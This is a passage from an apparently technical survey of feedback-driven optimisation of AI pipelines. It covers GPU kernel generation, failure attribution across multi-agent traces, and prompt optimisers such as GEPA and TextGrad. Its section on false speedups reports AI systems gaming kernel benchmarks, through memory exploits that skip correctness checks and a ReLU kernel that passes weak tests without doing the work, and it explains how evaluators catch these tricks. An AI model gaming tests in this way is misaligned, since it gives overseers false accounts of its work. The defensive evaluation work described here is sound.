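It may be too early to use a profile even when one is available. For basic operations, *CuTeGen* (2026) first has the model improve a kernel's overall structure and only later shows it profiling data. This delay plausibly keeps the model from tuning the details of a design it should replace. For simpler operations, where most of the work is choosing good settings, *CuTeGen* shows the data earlier.

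### Cloud costs and schedules

A profile can also record spending or machine use. Agrawal and colleagues applied optimize_anything to CloudCast, the problem of copying data from one cloud location to several others as cheaply as possible when providers charge for data that leaves their networks. The starting program used Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path to each destination separately, so its routes can incur charges for the same expensive link more than once.

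The evaluator returned the route for each part of the data, the load on each link and a breakdown of the costs. The final program shares links between destinations and favours links within the same provider. It cut costs by 40.2% compared with Dijkstra's algorithm.

The other problem, Can't Be Late, is to finish a job by a deadline using cheap spot machines, which can become unavailable at any time, and reliable but expensive on-demand machines. optimize_anything used the timelines of machine availability and use to turn a simple deadline check into a policy that cut costs by 7.8%.

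The new policy tracks how long spot machines have been unavailable and checks whether a switch is worth the cost. At assumed hourly prices of 1.0 for an on-demand machine and 0.3 for a spot machine, switching to spot saves 0.7 per hour but requires a restart. If a restart takes 12 minutes, the savings cover its cost after about 17 minutes of work. To leave a margin, the policy stays on the on-demand machine unless at least 1.5 times that much work remains.

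Total cost alone would not show that spot machines tend to disappear for long periods, so the timelines plausibly helped. But neither problem had a score-only control, and the savings also depend on how good the starting program was. Agrawal and colleagues' system had a combined score of 96.6 on the two problems, against 92.9 for OpenEvolve, but the systems differ in more than their feedback.

### When a speedup is false

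In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which it said could make common operations 10 to 100 times faster than in PyTorch. CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported the same month that a Twitter user had examined some of the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels and found that they cheated the evaluation.

Sakana AI acknowledged the problem and apologised. In a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company described "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. It also said the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

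Later that year, the company's researchers ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured how much such loopholes could affect the results (Lange, Sun et al., 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The system's average speedup was 3.13×, but fell to 1.49× when they excluded tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had false speedups of 50× to 120×.

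The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a memory exploit that requires no calculation. PyTorch computes the correct answer first and leaves it in memory. The new kernel does nothing, but the evaluator reads its output from that memory, so it gets the correct answer and records a very short time. Overwriting the memory before running the new kernel prevents this.

Timing errors can have a similar effect. The main program continues while the GPU works, so a timer that doesn't wait for the GPU may measure only how long it took to submit the work. A timer can also miss a kernel that runs in a separate queue, so the evaluator should wait for all queues to finish before it stops the timer. Lange and colleagues' benchmark, robust-kbench, also uses several timing methods, so that an error in one is easier to spot.

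A kernel can pass weak correctness tests without doing the required work. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive, so the kernel passed by returning them unchanged, and it scored a speedup of 374×. Zhang and colleagues now run hidden tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and the −1 test catches the ReLU shortcut.

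A model can easily skip work on some tasks because their answers barely vary. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, excluded 43 KernelBench tasks for reasons that included constant outputs and outputs within about 0.01 of zero. Gai and colleagues' test accepts errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros can pass on a task with outputs that small. These examples show that a model can exploit measured speedup, although Gai and colleagues say that using it instead of a model's own assessment eliminates the risk of reward hacking.

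A genuine measurement can still be misleading if the baseline is slow. KernelBench originally ran PyTorch without TF32, a single setting that makes many matrix calculations much faster with a small loss of precision. When Zhang and colleagues turned it on for the baseline and added their hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, which is slower than PyTorch. None of the seven models they tested beat PyTorch on average.

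On tasks that combine several operations, the slow baseline inflated speedups more than cheating did. Enabling TF32 in the baseline reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests reduced it only slightly further, to 0.85×. These models had no feedback between attempts, so the result doesn't rule out real gains from systems that use profiling. But Gai and colleagues' most effective advice was to use the GPU's matrix units, and if their PyTorch baseline wasn't using those units, some of the reported gain would disappear with a better baseline.

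Very short tasks are also misleading because the time needed to start a kernel can hide improvements to it. If starting a kernel takes 10 microseconds and a new version cuts its own running time from 2 microseconds to 1, the measured total falls from 12 to 11, so a twofold speedup looks like a 9% speedup. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged many tasks so that they take between 1 and 15 ms, which makes the starting time negligible.

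The hardware limits from the worked example can reveal many false speedups, even when the trick behind them is unknown. A 374-fold speedup over the original 4 ms would mean adding the arrays in about 0.01 ms, more than 100 times faster than the memory can supply the data. Profiling data can also reveal false speedups, since a kernel that should move 1.2 GB but shows almost no memory traffic is probably skipping the work.

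A kernel can stay within these limits and still break the rules, for example by calling PyTorch's own version of the operation. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) therefore reviews the code as well. When it compared its results with Sakana AI's published kernels, for each task it used the fastest kernel that was listed as correct and didn't game the test or rely only on PyTorch. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab likewise recommends inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand, even after they pass every automated check, because models keep finding new exploits.

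## Finding which component failed

After reading the feedback record for the Madeira question, a developer still has to decide which step to fix: the first search, the summary, the second search or the final answer.

### Separating the possible faults

The evaluator's count of required articles after each search narrows down which component failed. The table below shows what the record would typically contain if a single step went wrong. It lists the query writer and the search tool separately for the second search because they need different repairs.

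| Step at fault | Found after first search | Summary | Second query | Found after second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 0 of 2 | Describes the wrong place | Follows the wrong lead | 0 of 2 |
| Summary | 1 of 2 | Leaves out Madeira | Can't name the archipelago | 1 of 2 |
| Query writer | 1 of 2 | Mentions Madeira | Repeats the question | 1 of 2 |
| Search tool | 1 of 2 | Mentions Madeira | Asks for the archipelago | 1 of 2 |
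| Answer | 1 of 2 | Mentions Madeira | Asks for the archipelago | 2 of 2 |

The counts alone are enough to identify a bad first search or a bad answer. The other three faults all produce the same counts, so telling them apart requires reading the summary and the query in the trace. A failure can also have more than one cause, such as a vague summary and a careless query.

Blame also depends on what each module is supposed to do. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point where failure becomes inevitable. On the Madeira question, this is the second query, because nothing after it can search again. Suppose a developer adds a module that checks the answer and can order a third search. If the checker approves the wrong answer, its approval becomes the decisive step, and the blame moves to the checker even though the query is just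 as bad as before.

Even experts sometimes disagree about what caused a failure. Chen and colleagues had experts label 220 failures independently and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the exact step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows more than one valid attribution per failure.

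### Four ways to assign blame

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole trace and the feedback and ask what went wrong, which can take a single call. This works if the mistake is visible in the text and the model identifies it. Some optimisers avoid part of the problem. GEPA, for example, picks a module first and then asks a language model what to change in its prompt.

TextGrad works backwards from the result, passing written criticism from each step to the one before it. On the Madeira question, the process would go roughly like this:

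1. A model criticises the answer for giving the parish's population instead of the archipelago's.
2. It works out how the answer module's input should have differed, and concludes that an article about the archipelago was missing.
3. It works out how the second query should have differed, and concludes that it should have named the archipelago.
4. It turns this into a criticism of the query writer's prompt, and then rewrites the prompt.

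According to *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025), the model that writes the criticism is typically stronger than the one that does the task. The number of model calls grows with the number of modules, since every link needs at least one. A mistake in one step can also affect later ones. If the criticism in step 2 wrongly says that the article was good and the answer module misread it, the query writer gets no useful criticism.

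Trace records a graph of the operations that produced the result and the values that went into each one. Its optimiser, OptoPrime, gives a language model the feedback and the part of the graph that connects the adjustable pieces to the result, in a form similar to a short program with its values filled in. The model then proposes changes to any of the pieces. It can therefore compare the summary and the query directly, without relying on a chain of criticisms. The graph also rules out operations that couldn't have affected the result, but this doesn't narrow the search in the Madeira pipeline, where every module is on the path to the answer. The developer has to make sure the graph records the relevant operations, and a large graph may be too long for the model to read well.

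None of these methods tests its diagnosis. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that occurs alongside it. It cites MAST, a study that derived 14 types of failure from 150 traces and found that verification failures are also common in successful runs. It also describes AgentLocate, a system that defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would change the outcome, but has a model estimate which step that is by reading the log.

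A controlled rerun makes the change and measures the result. For the Madeira question, a developer could keep the first search and the summary, replace the second query with "Madeira archipelago population", and run the remaining steps 20 times. The developer also needs to rerun the original query 20 times, because a language model's output varies from run to run. Suppose the new query leads to 16 correct answers. The better query made a large difference if the original leads to only one, but the original failure was mostly bad luck if it leads to 14. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses this kind of comparison, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls the rerun of the original action a placebo.

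The choice of replacement affects what the test can show. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same model repeat a step and measures how the outcomes shift. This needs no hand-written correction, but if the query writer always repeats the question, its new attempts will fail too and the step will appear to have little effect. The method also estimates Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over the orders in which the steps could change. This is useful when a better summary and a better query help only together. The validation used synthetic failures with known causes, which may be easier to analyse than real ones.

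Successful repairs don't always reveal the original mistake. Blocking articles that the pipeline has already retrieved might fix the Madeira question, even though the query writer caused the failure. *ReplayRCA* credits a diagnosis for any effective intervention, and acknowledges that the intervention may not address the earliest cause. Such a diagnosis is often good enough for a developer who mainly wants a working pipeline.

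| Method | Extra work per failure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace | One or a few model calls | The mistake is visible in the text |
| TextGrad | At least one call per link | Each criticism in the chain is right |
| Trace with OptoPrime | Recording the graph, then about one call | The graph is complete and short enough to read |
| Controlled rerun | Many partial runs for each suspected step | The developer can restore the earlier state |

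Restoring the state is easy when an agent has only searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but hard when it has sent emails or changed a live database. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that, even when the state can be restored, rerunning a full task takes a lot of resources and later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. A sensible compromise is to use a less resource-intensive method to pick the one or two components most likely to have failed, and rerun only those.

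### How often models blame the right step

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether models can find the responsible agent and the decisive step in a failed run. An agent here plays much the same role as a module, but it may act many times in one run. The benchmark has 184 annotated failures from hand-built and automatically generated multi-agent systems. According to Chen and colleagues, the published results for one underlying model are 51.1–54.3% for finding the agent and 12.5–13.5% for finding the step.

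*DeFA* (2026) later tests three models that read the log one step at a time. They identify the agent at fault in 41–47% of cases and the exact step in 22–27%, but come within three steps of it about 60% of the time. That accuracy could save a developer a lot of reading in a 50-step run, but it would barely help locate the fault in a pipeline with three modules.

Attributing failures in Who&When is difficult partly because it records what agents wrote but not what they were given. Chen and colleagues estimate that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, includes every agent's full input and lets researchers rerun the system. It covers 220 failures from three systems, including a coding agent. The results below are for judges that also had the correct answer or test result.

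| Method | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| One step at a time | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Binary search through the trace | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Agent that looks up parts of the trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same agent with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Having the inputs affected accuracy much more than the choice between the better methods. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the description of the system, the agent without reruns went from identifying the right component in 66% of failures to 54%, and the right step from 30% to 17%. Reruns raised accuracy on steps by only three points, or six more of the 220 failures, two in each system. This gain could easily be luck. The agent also had to choose which steps to test, so the result doesn't show how well reruns work when the developer tests every module.

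Early mistakes can be especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, a system with a central planner, step accuracy was 8% for failures in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may not cause visible problems until much later. If an optimiser edits whichever component the judge blames, about one edit in three would change the wrong component, even with the best result in the table.

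Other researchers have improved on the early Who&When results. *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) first narrows down the part of the run that contains the failure, then looks for the step, and reports gains of up to 24.27% in step accuracy. *AgenTracer* (Zhang et al., 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model on failures labelled using reruns and deliberately inserted faults. The model beats much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18.18% on Who&When. Its feedback also improved existing multi-agent systems by 4.8–14.2%, which is better evidence of usefulness than agreement with a label. The 24.27% and 18.18% figures don't establish the best accuracy to date, since each is the largest gain over a particular set of baselines.

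*Who&When Pro*, the 2026 successor to Who&When, creates failures with known causes, so people don't have to judge what caused each one. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts an error at one step and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, Who&When Pro keeps only the errors that turn success into failure. This produced 12,326 failures from 26 other benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks.

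Inserted errors can be easy to recognise from their wording alone. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied 311 runs with inserted errors from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56–59% of them. A simple classifier found it in all 311, even though it looked only at the words in one step at a time and couldn't compare steps. The inserted text may state the mistake plainly, or it may contain traces of how the benchmark created it.

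Models that Xu and Gao trained on the ALFAgent labels scored 99.7–100%, but they relied partly on another clue, which was that the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while the untrained judges they tested lost at most 9. Other judges trained on inserted faults could have the same problem. This is less of a concern for *AgenTracer*'s model because its Who&When score comes from separate failures that people annotated.

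Natural failures are a fairer test than inserted ones. Xu and Gao also used AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both. On its 55 natural failures, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each identified the first faulty turn 54.5% of the time, compared with 20% for a word-based classifier. On the inserted failures, the classifier beat GPT-4.1 by 65.7% to 48.1%. The models are therefore doing some real diagnosis, but they still miss the first faulty turn in nearly half of the natural failures.

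### Does written criticism work like a gradient?

TextGrad is named after the gradients used to train neural networks. A gradient measures how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, and it is computed by applying the chain rule backwards through the network. Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested whether written criticism behaves like a gradient in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025). They optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators.

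The first experiment replaced the chain of criticisms with a single request for a better prompt. The chain did significantly better only on the liar puzzles, and only when the optimiser accepted every new prompt without checking it on validation questions. On arithmetic, the single request may have done better.

Giving the optimiser wrong answers to all the training questions did not make the optimised prompts significantly worse on any dataset, whereas a neural network trained this way would learn to give wrong answers. Withholding the answers entirely did make the prompts worse, but only on the liar puzzles.

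The optimiser also ran for 100 steps on 30 questions. A neural network would usually begin to memorise such a small set, and its training score would keep rising while its test score stalled. Here, the training score after ten passes was about the same as after one. The optimiser also failed to learn a consistent set of wrong answers.

Melcer and colleagues think the method mostly finds general advice, such as to reason step by step or follow the required format, and rarely learns from a particular question. One of their best prompts for the liar puzzles included the rule that every puzzle has a definite answer. The rule is false and came from a critic that had misjudged a puzzle, but it raised the score because the model answered "unknown" too often and that is seldom the right answer. A better score after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis behind the edit was correct.

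The strongest defence of TextGrad is that these experiments optimised one prompt for one model call. Its chain of criticisms is meant to pass blame between modules, and here there was only one. A single request may work less well for a long pipeline, where the model would have to consider everything at once. The experiments could also have missed smaller effects. Comparisons with 30 runs had a 79% chance of detecting a large difference, but those that selected prompts on validation questions had five runs and a 12% chance.

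Melcer and colleagues' own results also show that feedback is useful. On arithmetic, the gradient-style method beat asking a model to improve the prompt without showing it any examples.

This reply is a better defence of the method than of the comparison between written criticism and gradients. If a weight had no effect on the error, its gradient is zero. But a language model asked how to improve the summariser's prompt will probably suggest something, even if the summary was fine. Written criticism has no reliable equivalent of a zero gradient, which is a serious weakness when the aim is to find out which module to leave alone.

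### Reasoning traces as evidence

A module's reasoning trace is faithful if the reasons in it are the ones that produced the output. This isn't guaranteed, because a model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out something its answer depends on.

Models that assign blame for a failure rely heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it from the ALFAgent runs, the three judges' accuracy fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. But the reasoning can also mislead a developer about the cause. In one of these runs, the agent treats a CD as a cellphone, and in another it declares a book ready to be placed before finding one. The benchmark caused both errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, though they look like ordinary confusion. The reasoning helps show where the run went wrong, but a developer who took it as the full explanation would try to fix the agent's attention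 instead of removing the instruction.

A model may also fail to find the mistake in its own reasoning. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) gave models a wrong attempt at a logic or mathematics problem and a correct solution, then asked them to quote the faulty sentences. GPT-5.2 quoted something within five sentences of a confirmed error in 57–67% of attempts. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model checking its own work, did so in 18–21%. Some of Qwen's failures were copying errors, since about a third of its quotes on the mathematics problems didn't match the text. Even GPT-5.2's figures are generous, because the instructions favoured flagging too much over missing an error and the measure doesn't penalise false alarms.

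A reasoning trace can be useful even if it isn't faithful. If one module passes its reasoning to the next, that text becomes part of the next module's input and can cause errors there, however it was produced. A developer can also check claims in the trace against the rest of the record. In the book example, the record shows at an earlier step that the book isn't there, so the later claim is wrong regardless of why the agent made it.

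A developer can also use the reasoning to decide what to test. If the query writer wrote that the Madeira question was about the parish, the developer could correct that sentence, let the model continue from there, and see whether the query improves. If it doesn't after several attempts, the sentence probably wasn't the main cause.

A developer can't safely infer that something had no influence on a module just because it doesn't appear in the module's reasoning. The query writer might copy a bad example from its prompt and leave no trace of this in its reasoning. The example would still appear in a record of the module's full input. Chen and colleagues consider that record more important for diagnosis than the module's intermediate reasoning.

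## Rewriting prompts and code from feedback

The feedback on the Madeira question points to the query writer's prompt, but a new prompt that fixes this question may not improve the answers to other questions, or may make them worse. An optimiser that rewrites text therefore has to test each proposal and decide which version to build on. GEPA does both in a short loop, and researchers use it as the standard comparison for newer optimisers.

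### GEPA's loop

GEPA starts with one candidate, the pipeline with its original prompts, and builds up a pool of alternatives. Each round has six steps:

1. Choose a candidate from the pool.
2. Choose one of its modules. GEPA takes the modules in turn, so it doesn't need to know which one is at fault.
3. Run the candidate on a batch of three training tasks, and collect the traces, scores and written feedback.
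4. Show a language model the module's current prompt and the collected material, and ask for a better prompt.
5. Run the revised candidate on the same three tasks, and discard it unless the score rises.
6. Score a surviving candidate on the whole validation set, and add it to the pool.

When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

Suppose a batch contains the Madeira question and two others, and the pipeline answers only one of the other two correctly. If it is the query writer's turn to have its prompt rewritten, the rewriting model receives feedback that the archipelago's article was still missing after the second search, and adds an instruction to search for the wider region. If this fixes the Madeira answer without breaking the correct one, the batch score rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and GEPA validates the new prompt. If it is the summariser's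 turn, the rewrite probably won't help, in which case GEPA has wasted only six rollouts.

Validation takes far more rollouts. HotpotQA's validation set has 300 questions, so each prompt that passes the batch check needs another 300 rollouts. On this task, Agrawal and colleagues used 6,871 rollouts and 64 rewriting calls with Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which implies that only about 20 rewrites passed the batch check.

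A rewrite that passes the batch check may be no better than the original. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 458 rewrites that had passed the check in runs of GEPA and several variants. On the full validation set, 233 scored better than the prompt they came from, 54 scored the same and 171 scored worse. The batch check saves rollouts, but the full validation set is needed to tell whether a rewrite is useful.

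### Choosing which candidate to rewrite

Suppose the pool contains three candidates with these scores on three validation tasks:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.53 |

An optimiser that always rewrites the candidate with the best mean would choose A every time and never build on whatever makes B good at task 3. GEPA first lists the top scorers on each task, which are A on tasks 1 and 2, and B and C on task 3. It then discards any candidate that is dominated, which means another candidate is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. B dominates C, so GEPA discards C. It then picks one of the remaining candidates at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks each one leads. A leads two and B leads one, so GEPA picks A with probability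 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.

Under this rule, GEPA would never rewrite a candidate that scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, because it leads no task. But that candidate would have the best mean, so GEPA would return it if the search ended there. Such cases should be rare when tasks are pass/fail, because every candidate that passes a task ties for the lead.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the rule with two alternatives on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, keeping the rest of the loop the same. GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always rewriting the best candidate raised it by 6.1, and keeping a shortlist of the best four by 5.1. On IFBench, the instruction-following test, always rewriting the best candidate lowered the pipeline's score from 36.9% to 30.4%.

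GEPA can also merge two candidates that have improved different modules, for example by combining one candidate's query writer with another's summariser. Merging raised the average score across six tasks from 65.2 to 66.4 for GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed OpenAI model, but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 for Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues used the same merge settings for both models and attribute the drop to the timing of the merges.

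### Results against GRPO and MIPROv2

The main experiments cover six tasks: HotpotQA, IFBench, HoVer (finding the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim), PUPA (getting help from an untrusted model without leaking private details), and two sets of mathematics problems. GRPO has to change a model's weights, so it ran only on Qwen3 8B.

| Task (Qwen3 8B) | Original prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
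|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO by about 6 points on average and scored lower only on AIME. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, or about a sixth as many on average.

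The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts. The full run used 3,593, and a developer couldn't have known at rollout 678 that no later prompt would be better. GEPA also gained least on IFBench, and with 294 test questions, its 1.7-point improvement could easily be chance.

The GRPO baseline, described in the appendix, trained a LoRA adapter of rank 16. Each step used 12 rollouts on each of four tasks, so 500 steps gave the total of 24,000 rollouts. HotpotQA had 150 training questions, so training went through them about 13 times. Agrawal and colleagues checked validation scores every 20 steps to allow early stopping, and tried several values by hand for the learning rate and two other settings.

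They also accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each weight update. The weights changed only 25 times in the whole run if these were full training steps, or about 1,200 times if each was a single rollout on the GPU. Too few updates could help explain why GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA. The LoRA add-on is a less likely explanation, because training all the weights on a simplified HoVer pipeline left a similar gap.

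MIPROv2 is a better-matched baseline because it also changes only prompts. For each module, it proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of worked examples, then uses Bayesian optimisation to predict from earlier scores which combinations are worth trying next. It relies mainly on overall scores and doesn't analyse why a rollout failed. Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA roughly the same number of rollouts as MIPROv2. GEPA's average was 7.0 points higher with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 points higher with GPT-4.1 Mini, and its prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter because they contained instructions instead of examples.

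### How much of the lead comes from feedback

GEPA and GRPO differ in much more than the information they receive, including how they search. On the four tasks used to test the selection rule, GEPA beat GRPO by 10.1 points, but a version of GEPA that always rewrote the best candidate beat GRPO by only 3.8. Both versions received the same feedback, so the selection rule accounts for nearly two-thirds of GEPA's lead on those tasks.

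GEPA can also change the query writer's behaviour on every question at once with one new sentence in its prompt, whereas GRPO makes many small adjustments to the weights. The model that writes GEPA's new prompts can draw on general knowledge about what makes a good search query, and GRPO has no such step. Qwen3 8B seems to have written its own prompts in these experiments, so GEPA's lead over GRPO probably doesn't come from the help of a stronger model.

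The results for TextGrad and Trace are another reason for caution. On GPT-4.1 Mini, Agrawal and colleagues gave both optimisers GEPA's feedback functions, except for the module-specific feedback, which neither supports. TextGrad averaged 59.1 and Trace 56.3. MIPROv2, which relies on scores, averaged 58.7, so written feedback alone wasn't enough to clearly beat it. Score-only controls, such as those on optimize_anything, are better evidence of what feedback contributes.

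### Improving code

GEPA can also improve a prompt for writing code. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write kernels for a new type of AMD chip and measured how much of the chip's vector capacity the kernels used. An agent that revised each kernel up to ten times, using compiler errors and profiling results, averaged 4.25%. Letting the agent look up passages in the technical manuals raised the average to 16.33%, and adding MIPROv2 raised it to 19.03%.

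GEPA reached 30.52% without giving the agent the manuals, using the best kernels from its whole search. A single prompt from that search reached 26.85%. But the optimiser received passages from the manuals as part of its feedback, and the final prompt includes facts about the chip, such as which functions don't exist. The feedback supplied knowledge that GPT-4o probably lacked, which is different from diagnosing a mistake.

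### Comparing versions instead of scoring them

Some outputs, such as drawings of a unicorn, are hard to score but easy to compare. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) presents an optimiser for these cases. The optimiser keeps the best version so far and asks a language model for a revision. An evaluator then picks the better of the two and gives a written reason. Even if the revision loses, the optimiser adds the reason to a history that the model reads before its next attempt. When a revision wins, it becomes the new best version and the history starts again.

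For the drawings, the model wrote SVG code, and GPT-5-mini compared the pictures in both orders to reduce bias towards whichever came first. In 39 of 40 settings, the drawings revised over five rounds won at least 80% of comparisons against drawings made directly from the judge's criteria, and in the other setting they tied. The same judge seems to have guided the revisions and picked the winners, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

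Prompts need an extra step because a prompt's results are spread over many questions. Feedback Descent sorts the training questions by which of the two prompts answered them correctly. A model then suggests what distinguishes the questions that only one prompt answered correctly, and a statistical test removes suggestions that the data don't support.

On four of GEPA's tasks, Feedback Descent averaged 62.4 with Qwen3 8B, compared with GEPA's 61.3, and 66.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with GEPA's 67.0. Lee and colleagues took the GEPA figures from the original paper instead of rerunning GEPA. In their first abstract, they claimed that Feedback Descent outperforms GEPA, but in the conference version's abstract they claim only that it matches GEPA, which fits the results better.

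They also use a simplified mathematical model to explain why reasons should help most when a text can vary in many ways. If each reason points roughly towards an improvement, the gap to the best possible version shrinks by a constant fraction per step. At 5% per step, it halves in about 14 steps, however many features can vary. With random guesses, the gap after N attempts shrinks no faster than:

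N^(−2/d)

Here d is the number of independent features. Halving the gap therefore takes at least 2^(d/2) times as many attempts, which is 32 times for 10 features and about 10^15 times for 100. The model assumes that the reasons are right on average and that small edits have small effects. Prompts can break the second assumption, as the trivia about honey and dolphins showed.

Molecule design is closer to this ideal. Feedback Descent edited molecules written as text, using feedback on their chemical properties, similar known compounds and simulated binding to a protein. Over 1,000 steps, it beat TextGrad on all six target proteins, and on three of them it beat the best of about 260,000 molecules in a database. Stanford AI Lab reports that it needed 3.8 times fewer binding simulations than REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method. Lee and colleagues attribute the lead over TextGrad to Feedback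 Descent's use of history, since TextGrad used only the latest molecule. But Feedback Descent also built each new molecule from its best one so far, which could explain part of the lead.

### Choosing which failures to show

GEPA shuffles its training tasks, so a batch may contain nothing relevant to a candidate's main weakness. AdaGEPA finds that weakness in the candidate's existing validation records and replaces at most one of the batch's three tasks with a relevant one. For example, if a booking assistant correctly identifies what users want but gets details such as times wrong, AdaGEPA can swap in a dialogue with many details. This takes no extra model calls, but a developer has to write or train the selection rule for each kind of task.

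Chen and colleagues got their clearest result on dialogues with services such as restaurant booking, where the model must track every detail of a request. In the first five pairs of runs, the model got 31.2% of new examples fully correct using AdaGEPA's prompts after half the rollout budget, compared with 23.5% using standard GEPA's prompts after the full budget.

AdaGEPA's advantage was smaller in ten further pairs. It was still ahead halfway through, but both methods finished with a validation score of 28.2%. On new dialogues, AdaGEPA scored 2.2 points higher for familiar services and 0.4 points lower for unfamiliar ones. It therefore seems most useful when the budget is too small to cover the training tasks, and less useful in a long run.

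Replacing more of the batch did not help. On AIME, choosing all three problems in the batch by a simple rule led to 1.6 fewer correct answers than standard GEPA, while choosing only one led to 0.4 fewer. This is probably because a prompt written entirely around a candidate's worst failures can do worse on problems the candidate already handled well.

### Adding notes instead of rewriting everything

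Agents that work in the same environment for a long time can accumulate many useful facts, such as how a particular app reports errors. A model that rewrites all its notes after every task may lose these facts. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports an extreme example from Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system that maintains notes for a model. The test used AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

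The ACE system stores its notes as a list of separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or hurt. One model attempts the task and marks which items were useful or misleading. Another extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into new or revised items. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. No model rewrites the whole list, so one bad output can't erase it.

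Zhang and colleagues report that ACE outperformed strong baselines by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so the lessons didn't come from a stronger model. ACE could also learn from the results of running code, without correct answers.

The collapse is only one example, so it doesn't show that rewriting is always dangerous. GEPA also rewrites whole prompts, but it keeps the old candidates and would probably reject a rewrite that did this much damage. The risk is greater when a system replaces its notes while in use and has no validation set to check them against. The example also suggests that long notes can help little for their length, since 18,282 tokens of notes improved accuracy by only three points over having none.

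Zhang and colleagues criticise GEPA for favouring short prompts, which can leave out details that an agent needs. Agrawal and colleagues found that better optimisers tended to produce shorter prompts. The two claims are compatible, because the long prompts in the GEPA experiments were mostly full of worked examples. It also takes more text to describe the quirks of a dozen apps than to state a general rule for writing search queries, which fits in a few sentences.

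### When rewriting doesn't help

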